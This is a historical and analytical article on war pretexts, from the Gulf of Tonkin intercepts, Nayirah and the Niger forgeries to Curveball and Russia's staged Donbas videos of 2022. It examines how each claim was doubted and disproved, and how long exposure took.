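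In 1971, the former Pentagon analyst Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history. They added evidence about the administration's plans, describing covert raids on North Vietnam and a resolution that officials had drafted before August 1964, but they did not disprove the second attack. Hanyok lists Ellsberg among the officials who doubted the attack, none of whom said so publicly at the time. Ray Cline, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, recalled that everyone knew Johnson disliked uncertainty.

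In the early 1970s two of Fulbright's aides, Carl Marcy and Norvill Jones, saw the intercepts. Jones thought the 4 August intercept was a boastful account of the battle on 2 August, and NSA officials could not contradict him. It had taken seven years for anyone on the committee's staff to read the evidence, a delay that is relevant to access to raw intelligence as a possible reform.

Hanyok's study, which found that there had been no attack, appeared in a classified NSA journal in 2001. The researcher Matthew Aid requested it under the Freedom of Information Act in April 2004. He learned that senior NSA officials were trying to block its release and told The New York Times. The newspaper reported that the officials feared comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq, and the agency released the study after the publicity, according to the National Security Archive.

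### Hanyok, Giles and the missing text

The agency soon published a rebuttal too, by Louis Giles, its director of policy and records. Giles agreed that there had been no attack and that the crucial translation probably combined two messages, but he denied that anyone had skewed or withheld intelligence. He pointed out that the NSA had distributed its reports to the CIA and the Pentagon, and that the uncertainty over "comrades" had reached Johnson. In his view, the October chronology was an internal history, so its omissions could not have misled the White House. He also argued that failing to intercept an attack order does not prove that nobody attacked. He quoted McNamara as saying in 1968 that the intercepts were "not the deciding factor" in the decision to strike.

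Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, showed that the last quotation came from Senator Stuart Symington, and that McNamara had merely agreed with him. Records of that afternoon also suggest that the intercepts mattered a great deal. The American commander in the Pacific, Admiral Ulysses Sharp, had asked to delay the strikes until he could confirm the attack. After reading about the two sacrificed ships, he told the Pentagon by telephone that the message "pins it down better than anything so far". Hanyok also found a memorandum showing that the chronology began as a joint review for the directors of the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own intelligence service.

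Giles was right that some of the ambiguity got through. The Department of Defense's *Chronology of Events on Desota Patrol and Incidents Involving the Maddox*, sent to the president's national security adviser that August, has "possibly two boats" in brackets beside "two comrades". But its covering memorandum calls North Vietnam's hostile intent "unmistakable". An official could know that one word was doubtful without knowing that the NSA had left nearly 90 per cent of the relevant material out of its accounts.

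The missing Vietnamese text could have shown whether the word was *dong chi* (comrade) or *tau* (boat). San Miguel's full translation is missing too. Giles suggested that the NSA had destroyed the Vietnamese original as routine, since the rules allowed staff to discard raw intercepts after issuing a final report. Hanyok replied that the missing items were numbered reports and their attachments, which the agency normally kept. The DIA's director had also written in December 1967 that the original intercepts were available in storage at Fort Holabird, Maryland, but by January 1972 the NSA could not produce this one. Either it disappeared between those dates or the director was wrong about what was in storage. The second explanation is plausible because the October 1964 chronology reproduced the Vietnamese originals of other messages but gave only a translation of this one.

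### Who lied about Tonkin

The sailors appear to have been mistaken. Historian Edwin Moïse's *Vietnam War Bibliography* describes two destroyers that "mistakenly reported themselves under attack". The NSA staff who chose the intercepts are harder to judge. Hanyok believes they sincerely thought there had been a battle and explained away whatever contradicted it. They deliberately presented a one-sided record, but probably not to support something they knew to be false. He also rejects the idea that the White House ordered them to do it.

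His finding that senior officials were unaware of the gaps fits an incident on 6 August, when a DIA representative told the NSA that McNamara found its latest summary insufficient. If McNamara had known what the NSA was leaving out, he would have had little reason to ask it for more. But he had heard Herrick's doubts, and not knowing about the gaps does not excuse him for disregarding them.

McNamara also misled Congress about something he did know. On 3 August he told Johnson by telephone that the covert raids, which the United States controlled, undoubtedly had a bearing on the first clash. Three days later, as Prados shows, he assured senators that the navy "was not aware of" any South Vietnamese actions, "if there were any". This is the clearest lie in the Tonkin affair, and the proof came from Johnson's recording of the call.

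### Nayirah, October 1990

Two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, a girl who gave only her first name, Nayirah, told the US Congressional Human Rights Caucus that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of hospital incubators and leave them "on the cold floor to die". The caucus was an informal group of members of Congress, not a committee, so she did not testify under oath. The organisers said that withholding her surname protected her relatives in Kuwait, but it also prevented reporters from checking who she was.

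Citizens for a Free Kuwait ran the campaign behind her appearance. *The News Industry* (1992), an article from the Middle East research group MERIP, calls the organization a front for the ruling family. The organization employed the American public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. Kuwait paid the firm $2.9 million in fees and $3.7 million in expenses over the first 90 days of the occupation, according to Phoenix New Times' *MIA*, which draws on a book by the journalist John MacArthur. PR Watch's *H&K's Baby Incubator Story Still Debated* reports an allegation that one of the firm's staff coached the girl. The staff member has denied it.

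Amnesty International gave the story more authority in December by reporting that 312 babies had died. President George H. W. Bush mentioned the incubators at least six times in the month before the bombing, according to the journalist Alexander Cockburn's *Human Rights and Wrongs* in the London Review of Books. On 12 January 1991 the Senate voted for war by 52 to 47. Seven senators had cited Nayirah's account in their speeches, according to a press report that Al Islam's *The Gulf Crisis and New World Order* reproduces. The vote was close, but nobody has shown that any senator would have voted differently without her account.

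Aziz Abu-Hamad, who had been investigating Iraqi abuses for Middle East Watch, a human rights group in New York, could already have told them that the incubator story was doubtful. He had not found a credible eyewitness, and Kuwaiti doctors and nurses in exile told him that the incubators had still been in place when they left. Amnesty's main witness, a doctor on the ruling family's payroll, had lowered his count of dead babies from 312 to the 72 he said he had buried, and he could not say how those 72 had died.

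Middle East Watch responded by leaving the babies out of its evidence to Congress on 8 January, a cautious decision that few people would have noticed. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported the omission on 17 January, after the bombing had started, and added that one of the largest hospitals in Los Angeles had just 13 incubators. Cockburn complains that the group's parent organisation then told its staff to say as little as possible, to protect Amnesty from criticism. He was involved in the dispute himself, but the group's failure to mention the babies to Congress supports his account.

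Nobody could check the incubator claim in person until Iraqi troops left Kuwait at the end of February. In March, Kuwaiti doctors told ABC News that the soldiers had not taken the babies. The Los Angeles Times' *Doctors Reportedly Deny Iraqis Took Away Babies’ Incubators* reported that infants had died because nurses had fled, and that the missing incubators were in locked storerooms. An Amnesty team visited in April and found no reliable evidence for the claim, but almost nobody asked who Nayirah was.

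MacArthur, the publisher of Harper's Magazine, revealed in The New York Times in January 1992 that the girl was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to Washington. This was almost fifteen months after her testimony and a year after the vote. Kuwait stood by her, and a Hill and Knowlton vice-president maintained that there was no reason to doubt her story, according to Stars and Stripes (1992).

Being an ambassador's daughter did not by itself make Nayirah's account false. The evidence against it came from Middle East Watch, which published its sixteen-month investigation in February 1992 because Kuwaiti officials and the US embassy had begun defending the claim again. The Roanoke Times' *Rights Group Rejects Baby-Killing Reports* (1992) reported that supposed eyewitnesses admitted they had only heard about the deaths from others. Middle East Watch also examined cemetery and hospital records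 and found "no basis" for the allegation. It accused the Kuwaiti government of spreading false accounts, apparently on purpose. Nayirah later told Kroll, an investigations firm that Kuwait had hired, that she had been in the hospital for a few minutes and had seen one baby outside an incubator.

The rest of the story may have come from rumour. Cockburn writes that early in the invasion, staff at a Kuwaiti maternity hospital moved premature babies out of two advanced incubators to save the machines from looters, and some of the infants died. Amnesty and Bush probably believed what they repeated, but the people who presented Nayirah knew who her father was and chose not to tell the public.

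### The Niger uranium papers, 2002–03

The letters that supposedly documented Iraq's purchase of uranium from Niger reached the American government through a journalist. In October 2002 Elisabetta Burba, of the Italian magazine Panorama, received them from Rocco Martino, a former informant who wanted to sell them. On 9 October she gave copies to the US embassy in Rome and asked for help checking them. The Senate Intelligence Committee traced what happened next in its 2004 report on prewar intelligence.

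A State Department analyst was suspicious as soon as he saw the file. One paper described a secret alliance of states, including Iraq and Iran, against the West. He thought this absurd and noticed that the paper carried the same odd embassy stamp as the uranium papers. On 13 January 2003 he told colleagues in other agencies that the uranium deal was probably a hoax. The CIA had received its own copies in October, but an office there filed them in a vault without showing them to the agency's Iraq analysts.

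The CIA had already circulated the alleged text of the agreement. A foreign service, widely identified as Italy's, had supplied it in February 2002, before any American official saw the papers. The CIA later concluded that these earlier reports rested on the same forgeries, so they were not independent support for the papers. The alleged sale of 500 tons a year to Iraq also looked impractical, because the French-led consortium that controlled Niger's mines would have had to overlook the loss. The CIA persuaded the White House to drop the claim from a speech in October. On 28 January 2003 President George W. Bush nevertheless told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa.

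The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, had been asking for the evidence since December. It received the papers on 4 February, 118 days after Burba took them to the embassy. Jacques Baute, who led its Iraq team, began checking them with an ordinary internet search. He and his colleagues found mistakes of several kinds:

- **Name.** A letter of 10 October 2000 bore the signature of Allele Habibou as Niger's foreign minister. He had left that post in 1989.
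- **Date.** A stamp showed that the same letter had arrived on 28 September, twelve days before the date on it.
- **Law.** A letter from Niger's president cited his powers under the constitution of 1965, but Niger had adopted a new one in 1999.
- **Form.** The president's signature was a poor imitation.

An IAEA official told the journalist Seymour Hersh that anyone using Google could have found some of these errors. AI might help a forger avoid them. The agency recognised the forgery within hours but took longer to establish whether anything else supported the claim. It questioned Iraqi officials about a 1999 visit to Niger and asked the Americans and British for other evidence. Mohamed ElBaradei informed the Security Council on 7 March, 31 days after his staff received the papers and 13 days before the invasion began.

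Nobody has proved who made the forgeries. Martino said he had obtained them through a contact at Niger's embassy in Rome and had believed they were genuine. In 2005 the FBI told the Italian government that the motive appeared to be money, not a wish to influence American policy. The British government maintained that it had separate intelligence about Iraq's interest in uranium, and an official British inquiry accepted this in 2004. But the White House admitted in July 2003 that the claim should not have been in Bush's speech. His staff had not forged anything, but some of them had received the CIA's warnings the previous October.

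### Curveball

Secretary of State Colin Powell left the uranium claim out of his speech to the Security Council on 5 February 2003, but he cited an Iraqi chemical engineer who had supposedly seen germ-weapon factories mounted on trucks. Powell called the engineer an eyewitness and said he had supervised one of these factories. The engineer was Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany in 1999.

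Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, questioned the Iraqi defector known as Curveball from early 2000 until September 2001. It sent summaries to the DIA, which turned them into almost a hundred reports for other American agencies. The BND would not let the Americans question him, saying that he disliked Americans and spoke no English. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that the DIA had passed on his information without testing whether he was truthful. His technical detail impressed CIA analysts. Some were also reassured by a second defector's report of mobile laboratories, although the DIA had warned in May 2002 that this man was a fabricator. No one attached the warning to the second defector's original report, and Powell used his claim too.

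Several officials had doubts about Curveball himself. The one American who met him before the war, a Pentagon employee working with the CIA, thought he had a hangover when they met in May 2000 and noticed he spoke English well. British intelligence told the CIA in 2002 that some of his behaviour was "typical of individuals we would normally assess as fabricators", although it still found much of his information credible. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, said a BND officer warned him over lunch that autumn that Curveball might be inventing things. Drumheller said he passed the warning to his superiors, but George Tenet, the CIA's director, and his deputy John McLaughlin denied receiving it.

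When the American who had met Curveball read a draft of Powell's speech, he wrote to a superior at the CIA to object. The superior replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said, and that those in power probably didn't care whether Curveball knew what he was talking about. The Senate committee published the exchange in its 2004 report. The reply shows that the superior had stopped caring whether the story was true, though the superior may still have believed it.

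UN inspectors tested part of Curveball's story before the invasion. He had described trucks driving in one end of a building at Djerf al-Nadaf, near Baghdad, and out of the other. The inspectors went there on 8 February, three days after Powell's speech, and found a solid wall blocking the trucks' route. On 7 March their chief, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that inspections had produced no evidence of mobile weapons factories. American analysts had seen the wall in satellite pictures long before, but had taken it for a temporary structure or a deception. The inspectors could not prove that no such truck existed anywhere in Iraq, so people who believed the story could easily discount their findings.

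After the invasion, American investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job at the site in 1995, years before some of the events he claimed to have witnessed there. The CIA was finally able to question him in March 2004. He could not explain the contradictions in his account, and the agency withdrew his reports in May.

In February 2011 Janabi admitted to The Guardian that he had made the story up. He said that he had been given "the chance to fabricate something to topple the regime" and was proud of having used it. His admission, eight years after Powell's speech, added little to what investigators already knew about the trucks, but it confirmed that he had lied deliberately. Most of the intelligence officers who passed on his story had believed it or had not tried hard enough to find out whether it was true. By his account, the BND had less excuse than the others, because its officers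 had tracked down his former boss in 2000, heard from him that there were no such trucks, and later come back to ask Janabi for more information.

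## How were Russian claims of attack tested within days in 2022 and 2025?

In the week before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russian state media and Russian-backed separatists repeatedly accused Ukraine of attacks. Journalists and volunteers disproved several of these claims within hours or days, mostly using files that anyone could download. In December 2025, Russia accused Ukraine of sending 91 drones at one of President Vladimir Putin's residences. Outsiders doubted that claim on the first day, but President Donald Trump seems to have changed his mind because of a finding by the CIA, which declined to comment publicly.

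### The evacuation videos

Separatists had controlled parts of the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, since 2014 and ran them as the "people's republics" of Donetsk and Luhansk. On the afternoon of 18 February 2022, their leaders, Denis Pushilin and Leonid Pasechnik, each posted a video on Telegram telling women, children and the elderly to leave for Russia. Pushilin said that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would soon order an invasion.

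Aric Toler of Bellingcat, which investigates conflicts using public sources, checked the metadata of both evacuation videos and found that they dated from 16 February, according to Meduza's *Metadata reveals that DNR and LNR leaders recorded evacuation announcements*. Mark Krutov posted the date of Pushilin's video on 18 February, and Serhii Sternenko noticed that Pasechnik's came from a folder named "the mongoose lunge", as Euromaidan Press (2022) reported. Axios confirmed the finding the same day in *Metadata shows pro-Russian separatists filmed evacuation video days earlier*.

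Bellingcat's Nick Waters explains in *Belling the cat. Metadata and manipulation* that most social media platforms delete metadata when somebody uploads a video, but that Telegram sometimes leaves it in. Anyone who downloaded the two files could therefore read their dates with a free online tool.

A wrongly set camera clock could also explain the file dates, but two leaders in two cities are unlikely to have both used cameras that were two days slow. A cautious administration might have recorded an evacuation order early in case it needed one, but that would not explain why Pushilin said "today, 18 February" on film. The heaviest shelling in the region since 2015 began on 17 February, the day after the filming. The file dates show that Pushilin did not record his order in response to the shelling, although they do not show who started it.

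### The chlorine plant

On the same Friday, the Donetsk militia's Telegram channel posted a dark, confused video of a firefight. The separatists said Polish-speaking saboteurs had tried to blow up a chlorine tank at a sewage works near Horlivka and that two of them had died. Russian state television said the footage came from a head camera that a wounded saboteur had thrown away, according to a Guardian report reprinted in the Taipei Times (2022).

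The file's metadata gave a creation date of 8 February, ten days before the video appeared. The folder that had held it dated from 4 February, and the file's original title included the Russian abbreviation for a sabotage group.

Investigators traced the sound of the explosions to a YouTube clip of a Finnish military exercise in April 2010. On 19 February, a day after the militia posted its video, a Twitter user named Ciaran Walsh published a comparison of the two soundtracks. He used spectrograms, which plot pitch against time and show loudness as brightness or colour. An explosion's spectrogram depends on the charge, the distance, the echoes from the surroundings and the microphone, so two separate explosions should differ in their fine detail. Walsh lined up a pair of explosions from each video and found the same small features in both. The interval between the explosions also matched,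 and he wrote that the "sync is perfect".

Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, published his own analysis on 20 February. The video's makers had apparently taken the Finnish soundtrack from the internet, removed some of the recruits' excited "ooohs" and laid it over new footage.

The matching sound is stronger evidence than the file date, because a wrong clock could explain a wrong date, but chance could not produce the same two explosions twelve years apart. The video came from the militia's own channel, so the noise can't be explained as an effect added by a television editor. But Walsh's method depends on finding the original recording, and an AI-generated soundtrack would not have one.

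None of this identified the makers, but Ukraine's intelligence service blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The episode reminded Finnish media of November 1939, when Moscow accused Finland of shelling Mainila.

### The burnt car

On 22 February 2022, pro-Russian outlets showed a charred car with three bodies inside on a roadside in the Donbas. They said the Ukrainian army had planted a bomb there, and local reports named a separatist commander as the intended target. Investigators had to judge this claim from the scene itself.

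Pete Norton, a retired bomb disposal expert, reviewed the footage for the BBC's *Ukraine crisis*. He saw no sign that anyone had buried a bomb in the road or that the car had been moving at speed. A moving car would probably have rolled on after the blast, but this one appeared to have stopped next to it. One skull also had straight cuts like those a pathologist makes to examine the brain, a procedure Norton said nobody could have carried out at the scene of an attack.

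Bellingcat put the same question to another explosive weapons expert and to forensic pathologists, whom Waters does not name. All concluded that the injuries did not fit a roadside bomb and that the victims had been autopsied before they were burnt in the car. People online had noticed the cuts by 23 February, a day after the footage appeared and a day before the invasion. The pictures showed that the bodies had come from a mortuary, but not whose they were or who had taken them.

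### Finding where a video was made

Geolocation means matching the buildings, junctions or hills in a picture to maps, satellite images and street-level photographs until only one place fits. Higgins, interviewed in *How to debunk misinformation coming out of war in Ukraine* (Kersley, 2022), calls it "an adult version of spot the difference". Geolocation works well on staged incidents because the people who stage them usually need to film on ground they control.

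On 21 February 2022 Russia reported that Ukrainian shelling had destroyed a border post and that Ukrainian saboteurs had crossed into Russia in armoured vehicles. Investigators found that the videos of both incidents came from the same place, well inside separatist territory. Russian television showed one of the wrecked vehicles. Sam Cranny-Evans, an analyst at the British defence institute RUSI, told the BBC there was "no compelling evidence to say it's a Ukrainian vehicle". Specialists at Militarnyy, a Ukrainian military website, identified it as a Russian-built version.

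Investigators traced a later video from the war to the place where it was staged. At 12.31 p.m. Central European Time on 27 March 2023, a pro-Russian Telegram channel posted dashcam footage of men in Ukrainian uniforms abusing a Muslim woman for speaking Russian. Russia's foreign ministry shared it. By that evening the volunteer group GeoConfirmed had placed the scene at a crossroads south-east of Donetsk, about 30 km behind the front, on land that Russian forces had held since 2014. According to Bellingcat's *How Online Investigators Proved Video of Ukrainian Soldiers Harassing Woman was Staged* (2023), a subscriber to another Telegram channel then visited the crossroads and photographed the same tree branches seen in the video. The ministry deleted its post without comment, but the Russian embassy in London left its copy online. A prominent Russian military blogger admitted that the video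 was fake.

### Weaker cases and claims without files

Some of the evidence from February 2022 was less conclusive. On 18 February an empty car that supposedly belonged to the head of the Donetsk militia, Denis Sinenkov, exploded near the separatist government building. The journalist Anton Pustovalov noticed that its number plate matched one on a much more expensive car that Sinenkov had used the previous summer. He suggested that the separatists had moved the plate to a cheaper car before blowing it up. BuzzFeed News' *Russia Is Spreading Garbage Information* describes the switch as fact, but the BBC treated it as an open question.

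On 17 February a shell hit a kindergarten in the Luhansk region, and the two sides disputed who had fired it. Russian state-linked media first said that separatists had proof the fire came from the Ukrainian side. The Ukrainian fact-checking group StopFake matched the damaged rooms to older photographs of a kindergarten on government-held land. Russian outlets then said that Ukraine had shelled its own kindergarten as a false flag. Geolocation had disproved the first story, but testing the second required evidence about the direction of fire. Another volunteer group, InformNapalm, judged that the shell had presumably come from separatist territory.

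BuzzFeed News counted more than 20 inflammatory reports in two weeks, none with evidence that outsiders could verify. They included claims of mass graves and of terrorists in a secret hideout. Investigators were most successful at debunking the claims that came with video, because they could examine the footage. If the separatists had published a written statement instead, investigators would have had no metadata or Finnish explosions to find, but far fewer people would probably have shared the statement.

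### The American warning

The United States had publicly predicted such a video. On 3 February 2022, State Department spokesman Ned Price said that Russia was planning to fabricate Ukrainian attacks as a pretext for invasion, and that one option was a film with corpses, false explosions, wrecked equipment and actors pretending to mourn. The chlorine video appeared 15 days later and the burnt car 19 days later.

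Matt Lee, a reporter for the Associated Press, asked to see the evidence. Price replied that he had just delivered it, meaning his own statement. "That's you saying it. That's not evidence," Lee answered, according to the transcript in the U.S. Department of State's *State Department Press Briefing* (2022). Lee reminded Price that the United States had wrongly said Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Price said the government had to protect its sources and released intelligence only when it was confident in it.

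Price said the government was speaking out because it hoped to deter Russia and, if that failed, wanted people to recognise the fabrication when they saw it. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner call the second idea "prebuttal" in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*. A prebuttal gives people a reason to doubt a false story before they hear it, rather than rebutting it when they may already believe it. The government planning the deception then has to drop the plan, change it or carry it out in front of a suspicious audience.

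Price also said that if Russia did nothing, this would not prove that it had never had such plans. Lee objected that this made the claim "unprovable", and he was right about the warning as it stood that day. Washington could say that it had been correct if a staged video appeared, and that the warning had worked if none did. People without access to the intelligence had to trust American officials, who had damaged that trust with their claims about Iraq.

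Later events make a specific warning easier to judge. Ukrainian intelligence had said in January that Russia was preparing a false flag at a chemical plant in Horlivka, and the story in the chlorine video was similar and set in the same town. BuzzFeed News found that several of the separatist files dated from around the time of Price's briefing, which would fit preparations American intelligence had already detected. It is unclear whether any of them was the film Price had described.

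### What the disclosures achieved

Price's briefing was part of a campaign by American and British officials, who had been publicising Russia's military build-up since November 2021 and turned in January and February 2022 to its efforts to create a pretext. In *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, Dylan and Maguire (2022) distinguish raw intelligence, such as an intercepted call, from a finished assessment and from a public statement based on one. Most of what the two governments released before the invasion were such statements, with the details removed, apart from satellite pictures and private briefings for trusted journalists. The public could not check a statement about what Russian intelligence was planning in the way it could compare a satellite picture of a field hospital with other images.

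Dylan and Maguire conclude that the campaign failed to deter the invasion, though they think future historians may find in Russian sources that it had some disruptive effect. Clint Watts, of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, had already said in The Hill's *US employs unusual intel strategy to counter Putin* that the disclosures had "short circuited" some of Russia's plans. That is plausible, but only the Russian planners could confirm it.

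The evidence of an effect on allies is better. In December 2021 the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, was still describing the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline from Russia as a private business project. By mid-February he was warning of serious consequences and calling Russia's claim of genocide in the Donbas "ridiculous". He committed to stopping the pipeline only after Russia recognised the two separatist republics. The French government was harder to persuade. Its analysts thought Putin was bluffing, and the Americans and British could not show the French their sources. General Eric Vidaud, the head of French military intelligence, later lost his job over the mistake.

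These changes followed the disclosures, but commercial satellites had also photographed the Russian forces around Ukraine, and officials were sharing more detailed intelligence with allies in private. The separatists' videos were also poor. Waters writes that the Russian justification was relatively unsuccessful in Europe and North America, but it might have failed there even without Price's warning.

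Higgins thought that foreign audiences mostly did not believe this kind of material. He said that Russians, especially older ones, tended to believe what they saw on state television. If he was right, the warnings and debunking mainly reached people who would not have believed the videos anyway, while the audience the Russian government most needed was watching state television.

Disclosing intelligence also carries a risk for the government that does it. In *Out of the Shadows*, a study for the US Army War College, Jones (2026) points out that every declassified report shows the adversary which person or organisation the United States is watching, so the adversary can tighten its security. Senior intelligence officials stopped the Obama administration from revealing what it knew about Russian forces in Ukraine in 2014. Jones does not expect public disclosure to become normal practice, but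 he thinks governments will still use it at times to support their diplomacy and influence an adversary without fighting.

### Valdai, December 2025

On Monday 29 December 2025 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Ukrainian drones had attacked a presidential residence overnight near the town of Valdai, in the Novgorod region north-west of Moscow. Trump had met Zelensky in Florida the day before to discuss a peace plan. Putin told Trump about the attack by telephone, and Trump said he was "very angry". When reporters suggested that the attack might not have happened, he agreed that this was possible, "but President Putin told me this morning it did".

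The official figures conflicted from the start. Lavrov said that 91 drones had flown at the residence. But that morning the Russian defence ministry had reported shooting down 41 over the Novgorod region, according to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group that follows the fighting daily. In the evening the ministry published a new total of 91, adding 49 over the Bryansk region and one over Smolensk to the original 41. The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Reveals More Details of Alleged Drone Attack on Putin's Residence* (2025) cites an earlier ministry report of only 18 over Novgorod, which may have covered fewer hours.

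The new total matched Lavrov's only because it included drones that had come down far from Valdai, including in the Bryansk region, whose border is about 435 km away. Bryansk borders Ukraine and has military targets of its own, so a drone there may not have been heading any further. ISW found no reports of drones coming down over Bryansk or Smolensk that night.

Fourteen residents of Valdai told the independent Russian outlet Mozhem Obyasnit that they had received no text alerts and heard no drones or explosions, according to The Moscow Times' *Valdai Residents Report No Signs of Claimed Ukrainian Drone Attack* (2025). One said that the whole town would have been talking about an attack. Residents also said that they usually heard drones and air defences, even during strikes far from the town. Sleep is unlikely to explain why they heard nothing, because the ministry's own timetable had drones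 coming down over the region from 3 a.m. until 8.30 a.m., when many residents would have been awake.

No footage appeared either. ISW noted, in an analysis carried by RBC-Ukraine, that Ukrainian strikes deep inside Russia normally lead to videos and local reports, as earlier strikes on military targets in the Novgorod region had done. A person close to the French president told Le Monde that France had compared information with its partners and found "no solid evidence" for the Russian claim.

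### The map, the wreckage and the CIA

On 30 December Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said he did not think there should be any evidence. The next day the defence ministry presented some. Major General Alexander Romanenkov showed a map of the drones' supposed routes, but did not explain how the military knew that those over Bryansk and Smolensk had been heading for Valdai. The ministry also showed a wrecked drone in a snowy forest at night, but nothing in the picture established the place or date. A man it named as Igor Bolshakov, from a village near the residence, said on video that he had heard explosions. The Moscow Times found a social media profile for him that gave Valdai as his location, so he may well be a real local resident, but his account contradicted those of the fourteen people who had spoken to Mozhem Obyasnit.

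The same day, CIA director John Ratcliffe told Trump that the agency did not believe Ukraine had been targeting the residence, officials told Liptak and Cohen (*CIA assesses Ukraine was not targeting a Putin residence in drone attack*). Trump then shared a newspaper editorial that accused Putin of obstructing peace. An unnamed official told The Wall Street Journal that Ukraine had been trying to hit a military target in the same region "but not close by", as quoted in *NSA and CIA find no evidence of drone attack on Putin's residence* (Diakonov, 2026).

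Officials who described the CIA's assessment said Ukrainian drones had been flying, but at a different target, which is a narrower finding than many headlines suggested. The editorial that Trump shared said the drone strike had probably never happened. If the officials are right, the Russian air force could have shot down real drones over the Novgorod region that night, and some of the wreckage could be genuine. The residents' silence fits both versions, because a strike on a distant military site might not have been audible in Valdai. Trump made the same distinction as the officials on 4 January. He said he did not believe the strike on the residence had happened, but that something had happened "fairly nearby", as quoted in Reuters' *Trump says he doesn't believe Ukraine struck Putin residence* (2026).

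The distinction also affects how to judge Russia's intentions. An air defence officer who sees drones approaching a region containing a presidential residence might misjudge their target. That mistake would not explain why Lavrov's figure included drones from Bryansk, or why Peskov refused to provide evidence for such a serious accusation. Both are reasons to suspect fabrication, but no order or insider has come to light to prove it.

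Russia replied to the CIA's reported assessment on 1 January 2026. The defence ministry said it had recovered a flight plan from one of the drones. The Kyiv Independent's *CIA rejects Putin's claim of Ukrainian attack on his residence* reports that Igor Kostyukov, the head of the GRU, handed an American military attaché in Moscow a drone's navigation controller and what he said was its decoded route. Kostyukov said the data proved beyond question that the residence was the target.

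Such a controller could be good evidence, since it may store the drone's planned route. But the GRU had held it for days before handing it over, so an American examiner would have to confirm that it came from a drone shot down that night and that nobody had changed the route. Trump rejected the Russian account three days after the handover, but he did not say whether anyone had examined the device. The public could not check the GRU's data or the CIA's assessment and had to decide which to trust, much as Lee had complained in 2022.

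The Kremlin used the accusation to harden its position in the peace talks, not to start a war, since Russia had already been fighting Ukraine for almost four years. Lavrov threatened retaliation and repeated demands from before the 2022 invasion, including Ukrainian neutrality and a much smaller Ukrainian army. On 30 December, a day before the defence ministry showed its map, Peskov said Russia would take a tougher line because of the alleged attack.

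## How long did exposure take, and did it come in time?

Governments used force after eleven of the twelve pretexts below, in eight wars. The twelfth, Russia's claim about Valdai, came in the middle of a war. In three of the eight wars, someone had publicly given good reason to doubt a pretext before the fighting began. In two, the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, someone had conclusively disproved at least one pretext by then.

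The exposure lag starts when a government, or people acting for it, first used the claim in public. Doubt counts only if it was public and came with a reason, since guilty governments issue denials as readily as innocent ones. The table therefore leaves out China's denial in 1931 but includes Finland's in 1939, which cited the border post's record. The entry for Gleiwitz is the weakest, because Britain and France rejected Germany's whole case without examining the raid. For Curveball, *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004), a study of the debate over Iraq, cites a Washington Post article from the day after Colin Powell's speech, whose headline called the evidence "anecdotal". Proof counts if it showed that the claim was false or arranged, even if it left open who had lied.

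| Pretext | Form | First credible public doubt | Lag to doubt | Conclusive proof | Lag to proof | Public before force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukden, 18 Sept 1931 | Staged attack | Lytton commission, Oct 1932 | 1 year | Tokyo tribunal, Nov 1948 | 17 years | Neither |
| Gleiwitz, 31 Aug 1939 | Staged attack | Britain and France, by 3 Sept 1939 | 3 days | Lahousen and Naujocks at Nuremberg, late 1945 | 6 years | Neither |
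| Mainila, 26 Nov 1939 | Staged attack | Finnish government, 27 Nov 1939 | 1 day | Aptekar, from Soviet unit reports, 1990s | Over 50 years | Doubt |
| Suez, 29 Oct 1956 | Prearranged invasion | Rumours in Paris | Days | Nutting's book, 1967; signed protocol, 1996 | About 11 years; 40 years | Doubt unclear, proof no |
| Tonkin, 4 Aug 1964 | Skewed intelligence | Stone, 24 Aug 1964 | 20 days | NSA's release of Hanyok's study, Dec 2005 | 41 years | Neither |
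| Nayirah, Oct 1990 | False testimony | Los Angeles Times, 17 Jan 1991 | 3 months | Middle East Watch, Feb 1992 | 16 months | Neither |
| Niger papers, 28 Jan 2003 | Forged documents | IAEA, 7 March 2003 | 38 days | IAEA, 7 March 2003 | 38 days | Both |
| Curveball, 5 Feb 2003 | False testimony | Washington Post, 6 Feb 2003 | 1 day | CIA, May 2004; his confession, Feb 2011 | 15 months; 8 years | Doubt |
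| Evacuation videos, 18 Feb 2022 | Invented emergency, on video | Readers of the file dates, 18 Feb 2022 | Same day | The same people | Same day | Both |
| Chlorine plant, 18 Feb 2022 | Invented attack, on video | Walsh, 19 Feb 2022 | 1 day | Walsh, then Higgins on 20 Feb | 1–2 days | Both |
| Burnt car, 22 Feb 2022 | Staged attack, on video | People online, 23 Feb 2022 | 1 day | Pathologists consulted by Bellingcat | About a week | Doubt |
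| Valdai, 29 Dec 2025 | Possibly an invented attack | Reporters and outside analysts | Same day | None in public | – | War already under way |

### Have the lags shortened?

In nine of the twelve cases, credible public doubt appeared within three weeks. Doubt came about as fast in 1939, when Finland answered Moscow the next day, as in 2022. Proof took anywhere from a few hours to more than 50 years, and it seems at first to arrive much sooner than it used to. It took at least six years for every pretext before 1965, but 16 months or less for those since 1990, apart from Valdai. This counts Curveball's case as closed when the CIA withdrew his reports, not when he confessed.

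Some of this change reflects differences in what was proved. The Tokyo tribunal established that Japanese officers had planned the Mukden explosion. Walsh discredited the chlorine video, but nobody has proved who ordered it. The lag for that video would still be growing if exposure required identifying the planners. If showing that the official justification did not hold up were enough, the lag for Mukden would fall from 17 years to one because of the Lytton report.

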